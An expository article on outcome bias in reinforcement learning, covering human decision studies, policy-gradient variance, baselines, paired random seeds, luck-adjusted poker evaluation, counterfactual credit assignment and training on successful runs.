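# Outcome bias in reinforcement learning: learning from lucky results and from logs of past decisions

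## Decisions, results and logs: the background

Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out instead of by what the decision-maker knew at the time. Psychologists first described it in people. It also matters in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, tries actions, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. The agent learns mainly from results, which depend partly on chance.

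Two medical cases show that a sound decision can have a bad result and an unsound one a good result. A woman has a 5% chance of having a cancer that doctors can cure, though treatment becomes more painful the longer it is delayed. She and her physician agree to treat at once only if the chance is 20% or more. An X-ray detects 80% of cancers but also gives a false alarm in 20% of healthy patients. A positive X-ray would raise her chance only to about 17%, so the test would add cost and danger without being able to give her a good reason to start treatment. One physician makes the sound decision to skip the test, but the woman turns out to have cancer. Another makes the unsound decision to order it, but the test comes back negative and the patient turns out to be healthy.

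In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 41 people to rate the thinking behind each decision in these cases on a scale from −30 to 30. The sound decision that failed averaged −9.3, and the unsound one that succeeded averaged 16.8. Luck explains only part of that gap, because the raters also favored testing itself. But they rated the same choice higher when the result was good. Ordering the test averaged 16.8 if the patient was healthy and 11.2 if she had cancer, while skipping it averaged −1.0 if she was healthy and −9.3 if she had cancer.

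### Judging decisions by their results

Baron and Hershey call this a bias only when the judge knows the result and has all the relevant information that the decision-maker had, including the probabilities. The result then adds no information about the quality of the choice, so any effect it has on the rating is an error.

In their first experiment, 20 undergraduates rated 15 medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician chose to perform a bypass operation on a 55-year-old man with chest pain. The operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across seven such pairs, ratings averaged 0.70 points higher after a success. Each student saw both versions of a case, spaced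 well apart, and many said they remembered their earlier rating and repeated it, which probably made the effect smaller. When the experimenters asked the last eight students whether results ought to count, seven said no, but those seven still showed the bias.

The original study had only twenty students. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the bypass case online with 692 people. They registered their hypotheses and analyses in advance and showed each person only one version. Participants rated the decision 1.78 on average after a success and 0.68 after a failure, a wider gap than in the original. The gap also appeared among people who said that results should not count (1.71 against 0.96), but only 44 participants held that view, and most thought that results should count. The evidence for the bias is therefore stronger than the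 evidence that people recognise it as a mistake.

In another of Baron and Hershey's experiments, forty people rated choices between gambles that a fair roulette wheel would settle. The raters therefore had little reason to credit the decision-maker with private knowledge, as they might have done with the physician. In one case, a man could take 200 dollars or an 80% chance of 300. On the scale from −30 to 30, his decision to gamble was rated 7.5 on average if he won and −6.5 if he lost. The ratings also varied with the result of the option he had turned down. Taking the 200 dollars averaged 15.1 when the gamble would have paid nothing and 9.3 when it would have paid 300.

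Outcome bias differs from hindsight bias, in which people who know a result overestimate how likely it looked beforehand. Outcome bias appears even when the judge knows the exact odds.

### When a result is good evidence

Results can sometimes help in judging a decision. If nobody knows what the decision-maker knew, a disaster is a reasonable first sign of carelessness. Results are also evidence about probabilities when similar decisions recur, and this matters more for a learning agent. Baron and Hershey illustrate this with a deck of cards. Someone who does not know how many cards are red can find out by drawing from the deck, but someone who knows that the deck is an ordinary one, and puts each card back, learns nothing from any number of draws.

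They based an experiment with 111 students on this point. Each student imagined a classmate who would choose decks on behalf of both of them, with a red card paying 20 dollars to each. One deck was ordinary and the other had an unknown mix. In one version, the classmate drew from the unknown deck first and then switched to the ordinary one. Switching is a poor move after a red card, which suggests that the unknown deck is rich in red, but a good move after a black card. The classmate who lost had therefore reasoned better than the classmate who won, yet the students tended to favor the winner. Of the 29 who read about the winner, 13 became more willing to let that classmate decide for them and 1 became less willing. Of the 29 who read about the loser, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

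Researchers continued to disagree about when it is legitimate to judge a decision by its result. Hershey and Baron later objected that research on this practice had often failed to show that it was a bias. Lipshitz (1995), in *Judgment by Outcomes*, called their argument fallacious and held that the practice deserves study whether or not it is a bias.

A reinforcement learning agent usually starts without knowing the odds and meets the same kind of decision thousands of times, so it has good reason to learn from results. The risk is that a single result can change its behavior too much. *Lessons from Luck* (2026) applies Baron and Hershey's term "outcome bias" to agents built on language models, which can write a lesson into memory after one chance failure and so abandon a sound choice in later runs.

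### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

The choice between 200 dollars and an 80% chance of 300 dollars is enough to introduce the standard terms. In the experiment, the money was a prize for visiting a holiday property. Suppose an agent makes this choice, currently takes each option half the time, and aims only to get money. Suppose also that the property company has records of earlier visitors, for whom a clerk chose the option.

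| Term | Symbol | Meaning | In the prize example |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | $s$ | the situation in which the agent chooses | the offer |
| Action | $a$ | what the agent does | take the 200 dollars, or gamble |
| Policy | $\pi(a \mid s)$ | the rule, possibly random, by which the agent picks an action in each state | each option half the time |
| Reward | $r$ | the number that the agent receives after an action | the payout |
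| Return | $G$ | the sum of the rewards in one run | 0, 200 or 300 |
| Value | $V^{\pi}(s)$ | the expected return from a state if the agent follows the policy from there on | 220 |
| Advantage | $A^{\pi}(s,a)$ | how much better an action is, in expectation, than the policy's average action in that state | +20 for the gamble, −20 for the 200 dollars |
| Logging policy | $\mu$ | the person, rule or model whose decisions produced the log | the clerk |
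| Propensity | $\mu(a \mid s)$ | the probability with which the logging policy chose the recorded action in that state | 0.1 for a recorded gamble, if the clerk picked it at random for one visitor in ten |

The gamble is worth 240 dollars on average, and the policy chooses it half the time and a sure 200 dollars the other half, so the value is 220. If the gamble loses, the return is 0, far below that value, but the advantage of gambling is still +20, so the decision was sound even though it failed. This example has a single step. In longer tasks, the return adds up rewards over many steps, often giving less weight to later ones, and chance can affect each step. An environment is stochastic when the same action in the same state can lead to different results by chance.

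Many training methods adjust the policy directly. The policy depends on a set of adjustable numbers, $\theta$ (in a neural network, its weights), and after a run the basic policy-gradient method changes them as follows:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \sum_t G_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Here $t$ counts the steps of the run, $G_t$ is the return from step $t$ onwards, and $\eta$ is a small number that sets the size of the change. The gradient term, $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$, is the direction in which to move $\theta$ to make the action just taken more likely. The method multiplies that direction by the return, so a higher return gives the action a larger boost, and a negative return makes the action less likely. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives a general version of the formula in which other quantities can replace $G_t$, such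 as an estimate of the advantage, or the return minus a baseline (a reference amount such as the value of the state).

### Noise and systematic error

On a single run, this update looks like pure outcome bias, because it credits an action with whatever happened next and has no term for whether the action was wise.

The goal of reinforcement learning does not have this flaw. Murphy defines it as choosing the policy that maximises the expected sum of rewards, which is an average over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The gamble's expected value is 240 dollars before the wheel spins, and a loss does not lower that figure. Errors arise when a training method has to estimate the expectation from a limited number of runs, or from runs that someone has filtered, altered or graded.

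We can calculate the size of the problem for the prize. We count the money in hundreds of dollars and let a single number $\theta$ set the probability of gambling through the usual logistic curve, starting at one half. Leaving out the factor $\eta$, a won gamble moves $\theta$ up by 1.5, a lost gamble leaves it unchanged, and a sure 200 dollars moves it down by 1. These events have probabilities 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5, so the average movement is +0.1, towards the gamble, which is the right direction. But half of all runs move $\theta$ the wrong way, and the standard deviation of a single run's movement is about 1.2, twelve times the average. Over 100 runs the standard deviation of the mean falls to 0.12, still slightly larger than the average movement. Over 10,000 runs it falls to 0.012, small enough to make the direction clear.

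Luck of this kind is noise. It raises the estimate in some runs and lowers it in others, and these errors average out over many runs, but they can still slow learning. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the updates of the plain method vary so much because they are often based on only a few runs. Using more runs reduces the variation. So does subtracting a baseline, which leaves the average update unchanged as long as the baseline does not depend on the action.

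Good and bad luck cancel out only if every run counts and both kinds of luck enter the update on the same scale. Many training methods break one of these conditions, often for sensible practical reasons. Suppose a trainer keeps only the runs that paid 300 dollars and teaches the agent to imitate them. All of those runs are gambles, and they would still be gambles if the gamble paid off one time in a hundred and were worth 3 dollars on average. Ten million more runs would supply more winning gambles to imitate, and the agent would learn to gamble with more confidence.

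Rescaling the rewards can do similar damage, even with every run still in the data. Trainers sometimes compress large rewards to keep the updates stable. If they take the square root of each payout, the sure 200 dollars becomes 14.1, while the gamble averages 13.9. This reverses the order of the two options, and more data will not correct it. The resulting policy might suit a designer who wanted a cautious agent, but it is the wrong policy for one who wanted the most money.

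A biased judge also changes what the agent is trained to do. The people who rated the roulette gambles gave the winner 14 points more than the loser for the same choice. An agent rewarded with ratings like these earns extra for winning often, whatever the size of the win. More ratings from the same people would measure their preference for winners more precisely but would not correct it.

Logs introduce errors that have little to do with how runs are scored. If the clerk gave every past visitor the sure 200 dollars, the log contains no evidence of how often the gamble pays off, however many visitors it lists. A log can mislead even when it contains both options. If physicians operate mainly on their fitter patients, surgery looks safer in their records than it is, because fitness affects both the choice of treatment and the result. This is called confounding. More records from the same physicians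 would narrow the margin of error but would not remove the bias.

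## Separating the effect of a decision from luck

Ordinary luck averages out over enough runs, but runs take time and money. Developers often have to decide which of two policies is better, or which of an agent's actions to encourage, from fewer runs than they would like. How many they need depends on how much of the variation in returns comes from chance, and on how much of that variation they can remove by matching chance events across runs or subtracting their effects.

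### How much of a return is luck

In the prize example, the variance of the agent's return is 7,600 (in squared dollars). The law of total variance splits this figure into a part due to the agent's choice and a part due to chance:

$$\operatorname{Var}(G) = \operatorname{Var}_a\big(\mathbb{E}[G \mid a]\big) + \mathbb{E}_a\big[\operatorname{Var}(G \mid a)\big]$$

The first term measures how far apart the actions are in expectation. Their advantages are +20 and −20 dollars, so this term is 400. The second term is the variance that remains for a given action, averaged over the actions. The gamble has a variance of 14,400 and the sure payment has none, so this term is 7,200. The agent's choice therefore accounts for about 5% of the variance in what it receives. In a task with many steps, chance also affects which choices the agent faces later, so the split is easiest to apply to one decision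 at a time.

The 7,200 has two parts. Suppose the wheel spins on every visit, even when the agent takes the sure money. The policy receives 250 dollars on average on a winning spin and 100 on a losing spin. The variance between those two averages is 3,600. This part is luck in the ordinary sense, because the spin raises or lowers the policy's average whichever action the agent picks. The other 3,600 is an interaction between luck and action, because a winning spin helps only an agent that gambled. Comparing two actions under the same spin cancels the first part but leaves the second.

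### Comparing policies on the same draws

Suppose one policy succeeds in 55% of runs and another in 50%. A developer who tests each on $n$ separate runs sees a difference in success rates that averages 0.05, with a variance of $(0.2475 + 0.25)/n$. For the better policy to lead with 95% probability, the average difference must be 1.645 standard deviations above zero:

$$n \approx \frac{1.645^2 \times 0.4975}{0.05^2} \approx 540$$

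That is about 1,080 runs in all. If both policies face the same random draws, and differ only in the 5% of draws where the better one succeeds and the other fails, the worse policy can never get ahead. The better one leads as soon as one such draw occurs. The chance that none occurs in $n$ pairs is $0.95^n$, which falls below 5% at $n = 59$, or 118 runs. Using the same draws for both policies therefore reduces the number of runs needed from about 1,080 to 118.

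This is the most favorable case. If the better policy wins on 15% of the draws and the worse one on 10%, the success rates still differ by five points, but the developer needs about 270 pairs. A lead is also a low standard of proof. The developer can infer little from it about the size of the gap, and choosing the leader from many candidates tends to favor a lucky one.

The saving depends on how closely the two results move together. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, gives the general formula for $n$ pairs with results $Y_1$ and $Y_0$:

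$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{paired}) = \operatorname{Var}(\text{independent}) - \frac{2}{n}\operatorname{Cov}(Y_1, Y_0)$$

If the two options' results have equal variance and a correlation of 0.9, pairing makes the comparison as precise as ten times as many unpaired runs would. If the results are uncorrelated, pairing doesn't help, and if they are negatively correlated, it makes the comparison less precise. In the prize example, the sure 200 dollars does not vary with the wheel, so its covariance with the gamble is zero, and testing both options on the same spin is no better than testing them on different spins.

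Sharma tested pairing on a simulated economy of 100 households, in which a government policy learned to set taxes with or without a universal basic income. Each of 22 random seeds (the numbers that start a computer's random number generator) was used for one run with the basic income and one without. When the government's goal combined output and equality, the basic income lowered the Gini coefficient of wealth, a measure of inequality, by 0.039. The 95% interval for the change was −0.052 to −0.027 in the paired analysis. Treating the same 44 runs as independent gave −0.097 to 0.018, a range that includes both decreases and increases in inequality. Across the three goals that Sharma tested, the correlations between runs with the same seed ranged from 0.68 to 0.99 for output and wealth inequality. These results come from a single simulator, so pairing may help much less in other systems.

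Reusing a seed does not guarantee the same luck. A typical generator produces one fixed sequence of numbers, and the program takes the next number whenever something random happens. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (Buffalo, Pearson and Klein, 2026) gives the example of an epidemic model that tests a vaccine with no effect. The program draws one extra number for each vaccinated person to check whether the vaccine worked. Every later event then receives a different number from the one it had in the run without vaccination, so the two epidemics diverge even though the vaccine does nothing. An agent that takes one additional action in a simulator can cause the same shift. The paper's remedy is to compute each random number from the seed and a label for the event, such as "person 12 meets person 40 on day 3", so that the number no longer depends on the order of events. The ineffective vaccine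 is also a useful check, because any difference between the two runs reveals a misalignment, although identical results do not prove that the draws match.

In card games, players can share random draws by playing the same deals. In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) had ten language models play two-player poker in every pairing. The models played each series of 100 pre-shuffled hands twice, swapping seats and cards the second time. Each pair played 20,000 hands, for a total of 900,000. GPT-5.2 won 46.6 big blinds per 100 hands (the big blind is a forced bet, used here as the unit for winnings), clearly ahead of the rest. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 won 17.6 and 12.8, and their uncertainty ranges still overlapped after about 180,000 hands each. Mirrored deals remove only the luck of the cards, and once two models bet differently on the same cards, they face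 different situations.

Language models also generate text by chance, drawing each token (a word or piece of a word) according to a list of probabilities. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) describes how to compare models using the same source of randomness. On benchmark questions, this can reduce the number of samples needed for a reliable comparison. When a judge picks the better of two answers, it can also change the models' ranking, because a win rate depends on how the answers are paired as well as on their average quality. *Scoring What Matters* (2026) also reduces the amount of grading. If a model and its updated version produce the same response, that response cannot contribute to the difference between them, so an evaluator who reports only the difference does not need to score it.

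### Scores adjusted for luck

Where nobody can replay the chance events, an evaluator who knows their probabilities can still correct for them. The correction needs a guess, $u$, at how much each possible event is worth to the player. After event $o$ occurs, the evaluator computes

$$\text{adjusted score} = \text{result} + \mathbb{E}[u] - u(o)$$

The correction lowers the score after a lucky event and raises it after an unlucky one. It averages zero by construction, so the adjusted score has the right average even if the guesses are poor.

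In the wheel example, suppose an evaluator guesses that a winning spin is worth 250 dollars to a gambler and a losing spin 50, when the true figures are 300 and 0. The average guess is 0.8 × 250 + 0.2 × 50 = 210. A win then scores 300 + 210 − 250 = 260, and a loss scores 0 + 210 − 50 = 160. The average score is still 240, but the standard deviation has fallen from 120 to 40, so the evaluator needs a ninth as many gambles for the same precision. With correct guesses, every gamble would score 240.

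Poker researchers developed ways to remove luck from match results because matches against people took so long. In 2015 the program Claudico played 80,000 hands over seven days against four professionals. It lost by more than 9 big blinds per 100 hands, which professionals consider a huge margin, yet the result was only on the edge of statistical significance. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) combines three corrections. The first removes the luck of the deal. The second treats a player's own randomised choices as chance events, which is possible when the evaluator knows that player's strategy. The third replaces the cards the player held with an average over all the cards the player could have held while acting the same way.

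Burch and colleagues tested the combination on a million hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. A program played against itself, so the true average was zero. The standard deviation per hand was 25.96 chips for the raw result, 21.29 after correcting for the deal alone, and 8.10 with AIVAT. The number of hands needed grows with the square of the standard deviation, so AIVAT needs slightly less than a tenth as many hands as the raw result.

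The same correction is now used to evaluate language models, and it can turn an apparent win into a loss. In *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026) had each model play 5,000 hands against a poker program stronger than any human. Measured by chips, GPT-5.4 beat the program by 29.1 big blinds per 100 hands and Claude Opus 4.6 beat it by 20.9. After the correction, GPT-5.4 lost by 17.8 and Claude Opus 4.6 by 20.4. For GPT-5.4, averaging over the cards it might have held accounts for about half of the 47-point change. Favorable deals account for another 9.6 points, and favorable choices by the opponent for 13.8. GPT-5.3, which lost by 26.3 in chips, had the best corrected result of all the models, a loss of 16.0.

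Later models have narrowed the gap. *PokerSkill* (2026) reports luck-adjusted results against the same opponent. GPT-5.5 lost 13.2 big blinds per 100 hands with a plain prompt and 5.7 with a library of poker knowledge. The library also lost 13.2 when it played by fixed rules without a language model, so the model and the library did better together than either did alone.

The average is guaranteed to be correct only if the evaluator fixes the guesses before seeing the results. In *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, Kim and Sandholm (2026) instead tuned the guesses on the hands they were evaluating, 10,000 published hands played by the poker program Pluribus and 13 professionals. When they tuned the guesses to make the scores vary as little as possible, all 14 players appeared to have won more than 200 big blinds per 100 hands, which is impossible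 in a game where one player's gain is another's loss. When they tuned for statistical significance, they could produce statistically significant evidence that any player had won, and also that the same player had lost.

Kim and Sandholm also found a legitimate way to further reduce the number of hands needed, by up to 43%. They gave less weight to hands where the guesses were uncertain, at the risk of some bias.

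### Subtracting a baseline

Training raises the same problem at every update, because the policy-gradient method weights each action by a return that contains luck. Subtracting a baseline $b$ from the return changes the expected update by

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_a\big[b\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big] = -\,b\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)} = -\,b\,\nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = 0$$

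The last step holds because the action probabilities add up to 1 for every value of $\theta$. The first step takes $b$ outside the sum, which requires $b$ to be the same for every action. The baseline can be random, as long as it carries no information about which action the agent took in that state.

In the prize example, with money in hundreds of dollars, the plain update moved $\theta$ by 0.1 on average with a standard deviation of about 1.2. Subtracting the value of the state, 2.2, gives these movements:

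| Event | Probability | Movement without baseline | Movement with baseline 2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble and win | 0.4 | +1.5 | +0.4 |
| Gamble and lose | 0.1 | 0 | −1.1 |
| Take the sure 200 dollars | 0.5 | −1.0 | +0.1 |

The average is still +0.1, but the standard deviation falls to about 0.42, so the agent needs roughly an eighth as many runs for the same precision. Only one run in ten now pushes the agent in the wrong direction, down from half.

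A badly chosen baseline increases the variation instead. With $b = 10$, the average movement remains +0.1, but the standard deviation rises to 3.9. A baseline that depends on the action can remove the signal. Subtracting each action's correct average, 2.4 for the gamble and 2.0 for the sure payment, makes the expected movement zero, so the agent learns nothing.

Trainers can estimate the value of a state with a second model. They can also start several runs from the same state and subtract from each return the average of the others, which is called leave-one-out. Some group methods also divide the difference by the standard deviation of the group's returns, which, unlike subtracting the average, can change what the agent learns to prefer.

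### What another action would have yielded

The value baseline subtracts the reward the agent could have expected before acting, but it doesn't remove the effect of luck afterwards. In the table, a lost gamble still moves $\theta$ by −1.1, the most of the three, although gambling was the right choice. A counterfactual baseline also accounts for this later luck by estimating what the agent would have received if it had acted differently while the chance events stayed the same.

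Two earlier methods also used information from after the decision. Hindsight credit assignment, which Harutyunyan and colleagues introduced in 2019, estimates how likely it is, given the result, that the agent took a particular action. If this probability is no higher than the action's probability under the policy, the action receives no credit. Counterfactual credit assignment, which Mesnard and colleagues proposed in 2020, trains a baseline that can use information from the rest of the run, including signs of good or bad luck. The baseline would bias the update if this information revealed which action the agent took, so the method adds a training penalty to keep the information independent of the action.

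Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026), in *Look Back*, construct the counterfactual runs themselves. They describe the environment as a fixed function, $x_{i+1} = f(x_i, a_i, u_i)$, in which the next state depends on the current state, the action and a noise term $u_i$ that contains all the chance. Their method, REINFORCE Look Back, then works as follows:

1. The agent completes a run with its current policy.
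2. At a state in that run, the policy draws several new actions. A counterfactual world model predicts how the run would have continued after each of them if the noise had been the same, with the policy choosing afresh at every later step.
3. The method compares the return of each version, real or imagined, with the average return of the others.
4. It multiplies each difference by the gradient term for the action in that version, and averages the results to get the update.

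Leave-one-out follows the same steps but lets chance take a new course in every version.

One of their test problems shows what the shared noise achieves. The agent sees a whole number $c$ between −10 and 10 and should choose the same number as its action $a$. The reward is $\sigma^2 - (c - (a + u))^2$, where $u$ is random with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. Multiplied out, this is

$$r = \sigma^2 - (c-a)^2 + 2(c-a)u - u^2$$

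Let $\sigma = 5$ and $c = 3$, and suppose the agent correctly chooses 3 but $u$ comes out at 10. The reward is −75. An agent that already plays well expects a reward near 0, so a value baseline would give the right answer an advantage of about −75. With the same noise, the wrong action 2 would have received −56, so the counterfactual comparison gives the right answer −19. If $u$ had been −10, the right answer would still have received −75, but action 2 would have received −96, for a comparison of +21. The two comparisons average +1, which is how much better 3 is than 2 in expected reward.

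Sharing the noise cancels the term $u^2$, which is luck common to every action. The interaction term, $2(c-a)u$, remains, so a single comparison can still favor the wrong action. As the noise grows, the standard deviation of $u^2$ rises in proportion to $\sigma^2$, while that of the interaction rises only in proportion to $\sigma$. The method therefore helps most when the noise is large.

Kim and colleagues prove that the update is unbiased under four conditions:

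- The noise terms are independent of each other and of the policy's own random choices.
- Their distribution does not change as the policy learns.
- The real run comes from the current policy, and the imagined ones use fresh random choices.
- The counterfactual predictions are exact.

The imagined returns then carry no information about which action the agent really took, which is what a valid baseline requires.

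Lower variance needs a further condition. Write $\sigma_{\text{luck}}$ for the standard deviation of the luck that all actions share, and $\sigma_{\text{inter}}$ for the largest standard deviation, over the actions, of the part that depends on the action. With $m$ versions of each run, the method is sure to vary less than leave-one-out if

$$\sigma_{\text{luck}} \geq \big(1 + \sqrt{m+4}\big)\,\sigma_{\text{inter}}$$

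With four versions, shared luck has to be about 3.8 times as large as the interaction for sharing it to help. In the prize example both are 60 dollars, so sharing the spin doesn't help.

In the number-matching problem, plain policy gradients and leave-one-out got worse quickly as the noise increased, while REINFORCE Look Back learned faster and more steadily. Counterfactual credit assignment did better than those two methods, but its results varied widely between trials. In a second problem, many agents shared one reward, so the luck in each agent's reward came from the other agents' mistakes. Exact counterfactuals required many interactions because every agent needed its own replays, and counterfactual credit assignment did better than REINFORCE Look Back for the same number of real interactions. REINFORCE Look Back did better when a learned model supplied the replays.

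The last test was the browser game in which a dinosaur jumps over or ducks under obstacles. Nobody had pairs of runs with matching noise to train on, so Kim and colleagues trained an ordinary image-generating model of the game and ran it backwards on each recorded step to recover the noise that would have produced it. They then ran it forwards with a different action. Each method had 15 training runs:

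| Method | Source of the extra runs | Collisions (% of obstacles) | Average survival time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | the real game | 7.31 ± 14.21 | 103.6 ± 29.0 |
| REINFORCE Look Back | the real game | 3.29 ± 0.36 | 113.9 ± 7.9 |
| Leave-one-out | learned model | 7.89 ± 14.10 | 97.5 ± 28.2 |
| REINFORCE Look Back | learned model | 3.77 ± 1.15 | 109.0 ± 18.9 |

Collisions fell by about half, but the spreads are a reason for caution. If they are standard deviations across training runs, a few very bad runs probably account for much of leave-one-out's average, and with the real game the two averages differ by only about one standard error. The evidence that the new method is more consistent is stronger than the evidence that it plays better when both methods succeed. All three problems also suit the new method, because the obstacles, the noise and the other agents' choices do not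 depend on what the agent does.

### A test of skill against luck

In *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026) designed a task in which the correct division of credit is known. In each 100-step run, an agent makes a series of two-way choices, the first of which leads to a "skill" branch or a "luck" branch. On the skill branch, the final choice gives a reward of 1 if correct and 0 otherwise. On the luck branch, a coin flip near the start gives a reward of either 0 or about 1, and the agent's later choices don't affect the reward. An agent that has learned the correct final choice should take the skill branch, because its average reward is then twice that of the luck branch.

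Their method replays a run with some of its actions replaced by fresh draws from the policy. The replay keeps the recorded chance events where it stays on the recorded path and draws new ones where it leaves it. The method credits each action with its Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among several contributors. An action's share is the change in the result when that action is replaced, averaged over all the orders in which the actions could be replaced one at a time.

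A version with only two choices can be worked out by hand. Suppose the policy makes each choice at random and a run on the skill branch has received a reward of 1. Redrawing only the final choice would lower the expected reward to 0.5. Redrawing only the first would lower it to 0.75, since half the time the agent would stay on the skill branch with its correct final choice. Redrawing both would lower it to 0.5. The final choice therefore receives a credit of 0.375 and the first 0.125. On the luck branch, the final choice receives zero credit. The first receives +0.25 when the coin flip gives a reward and −0.25 when it does not, so luck still affects the credit in a single run, but its effect cancels on average.

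In the full task, Li and colleagues also added random noise to every reward. They gave each method 50 training attempts of up to 3,000 episodes (complete runs of the task) at each noise level. An attempt succeeded if, for 200 episodes in a row, the agent gave the best action a probability above 0.9 wherever the choice mattered. Without noise, several older methods matched or slightly beat the new one. When the noise had a standard deviation of 3, three times the largest reward for skill, the new method did better than all the others, and both plain policy gradients and PPO, a widely used refinement of them, failed. Hindsight credit assignment failed even without noise because it looks back from the final observation, which is the same whichever branch the agent took.

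The new method simulated twice as many steps per episode, once for the real run and once for the replay, but it needed at most a quarter as many episodes, so it used less simulation overall. On a second benchmark, where the agent had to make up to 25 correct choices in a row, the method used 16 replays per run. It again learned in fewer episodes than its rivals, but it did not use less simulation overall.

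Similar comparisons can divide credit within a team of language models. In *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained one model to write out reasoning and a second to give the final answer. They credited the first with the difference between the team's score and the second model's score when working alone. The solo score is a valid baseline because it does not depend on what the first model wrote, but the solo answer comes from a separate random draw, so the comparison does not cancel luck as a replay does. For all four base models in the main experiment, accuracy on the MATH500 test was one to two percentage points higher than when both models received the same reward. Results elsewhere were mixed, with one model gaining 15 points and another losing 12.5 on a smaller set of competition problems. The counterfactual version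 also used more computation.

### Wrong models and undecided counterfactuals

Errors in a learned counterfactual model can bias the update. If the model tends to overestimate what the safe option would have paid whenever a gamble fails, it will push the agent away from gambling in every training batch. Kim and colleagues show that the bias is at most the model's average error in predicting returns multiplied by the largest possible size of the gradient term. In the prize example, that size is 0.5 and the correct average movement is 0.1, so with an average error of 20 dollars the bound allows a bias as large as the correct movement. Errors are likely to grow when the policy reaches situations that were rare in the model's training data.

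Even perfect data may not show what would have happened under a different decision. Suppose the weaker of the two earlier policies, which succeed 55% and 50% of the time, has just failed. If the better policy succeeds wherever the weaker one does, as in the example with 59 pairs, it would have had a 10% chance of succeeding this time. If chance affects the two policies independently, the figure is 55%. If the better policy succeeds in every case where the weaker one fails, it is 100%. All three causal models predict the same success rates, so no number of separate trials of the two policies can distinguish them.

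The ambiguity matters far less for training than for judging a single decision. Kim and colleagues prove that exact counterfactuals from any causal model that fits the environment's probabilities leave the expected update unchanged, so the choice between such models affects only how much the updates vary. A simulator with properly matched random numbers can replay one simulated infection and show whether a vaccine would have prevented it. Buffalo and colleagues point out that observing real patients cannot show this, because each patient either receives the treatment or does not. Hospital records can help estimate how many men like the bypass patient survive with and without surgery, but they cannot establish whether he would have lived if his physician had decided against surgery.

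## Training only on the runs that succeeded

In success conditioning, the trainer collects runs, keeps the ones that reached a desired result, and trains the policy to imitate the actions in them. Unlike baselines and counterfactual replays, this does not require estimating what a run would have returned on average or after a different action.

Developers of language models call this rejection sampling followed by fine-tuning. A model writes several answers to each question, a checker or a scoring model discards the poor ones, and the developer trains the model on the rest. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, says the training of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-R1, among other systems, included this step. Robotics researchers also train on successful runs. *Direct Experience World-Model Optimization* (2026) describes a model that predicts both what will happen next and which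 action to take. The model learns to predict what happens next from both successes and failures, but it learns actions only from successes.

A related family of methods keeps every run and labels it with its result. *Reward-Conditioned Policies* (Kumar, Peng and Levine, 2019) treats any run, however poor, as a perfect example of how to get the return it got. A policy trained on such examples takes the desired return as an input, so the user can ask for a high one.

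The best-known model of this kind is Decision Transformer, which Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) built on the transformer, the type of network behind language models. For each step of a recorded run, the trainer adds up the rewards from that step to the end, a sum called the return. The model learns to predict the recorded action from this return and recent states and actions. To use the model, the operator sets a target return, the model picks an action, and the operator lowers the target by the reward received before the next step. According to *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026), users generally set the first target above the highest return theoretically possible, although a target that is much too high or too low makes the model perform worse.

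Chen and colleagues wrote that their model "simply outputs the optimal actions". Later work showed that this approach can fail badly when chance affects the return.

### What the trained policy does

Suppose that a policy $\pi_0$ produced the runs and that each run either succeeds ($R = 1$) or fails ($R = 0$). Let $Q(s,a)$ be the probability of success after action $a$ in state $s$, and let $V(s)$ be the probability of success from that state under $\pi_0$. If the trainer has unlimited data and the model fits them perfectly, the trained policy $\pi_+$ chooses each action as often as it appears in the successful runs. Bayes' rule gives that frequency:

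$$\pi_+(a \mid s) = P(a \mid s, R=1) = \frac{\pi_0(a \mid s)\,P(R=1 \mid s,a)}{P(R=1 \mid s)} = \pi_0(a \mid s)\,\frac{Q(s,a)}{V(s)}$$

Training therefore multiplies the probability of each action by its success rate divided by the average success rate. An action that succeeds twice as often as average becomes twice as likely, and an action the old policy never took keeps a probability of zero. Since $Q = V + A$, where $A$ is the advantage, the multiplier is also $1 + A(s,a)/V(s)$.

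The discarded failures still affect the result, because an action that often fails leaves fewer successful runs to imitate. With enough data, a lucky success does no harm by itself. The quality of the trained policy depends on what the trainer counted as a success.

### The gambling example

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, constructed a small game in which a return-conditioned policy fails however much data it has. The agent makes one choice:

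| Action | Possible returns | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Large gamble | 5 or −15, equally likely | −5 |
| Small gamble | 1 or −6, equally likely | −2.5 |
| Safe action | always 1 | 1 |

A policy that picks each action a third of the time produces the training data. Suppose the user then asks for a return of 1. The safe action always gives that return, so it supplies one third of all runs as examples. The small gamble gives it half the time, so it supplies one sixth. The trained policy therefore takes the safe action two thirds of the time and the small gamble one third of the time, and its average return is

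$$\tfrac{2}{3} \times 1 + \tfrac{1}{3} \times (-2.5) \approx -0.17$$

A sure return of 1 was available in every run. More data from the same source would only bring the two proportions closer to two thirds and one third.

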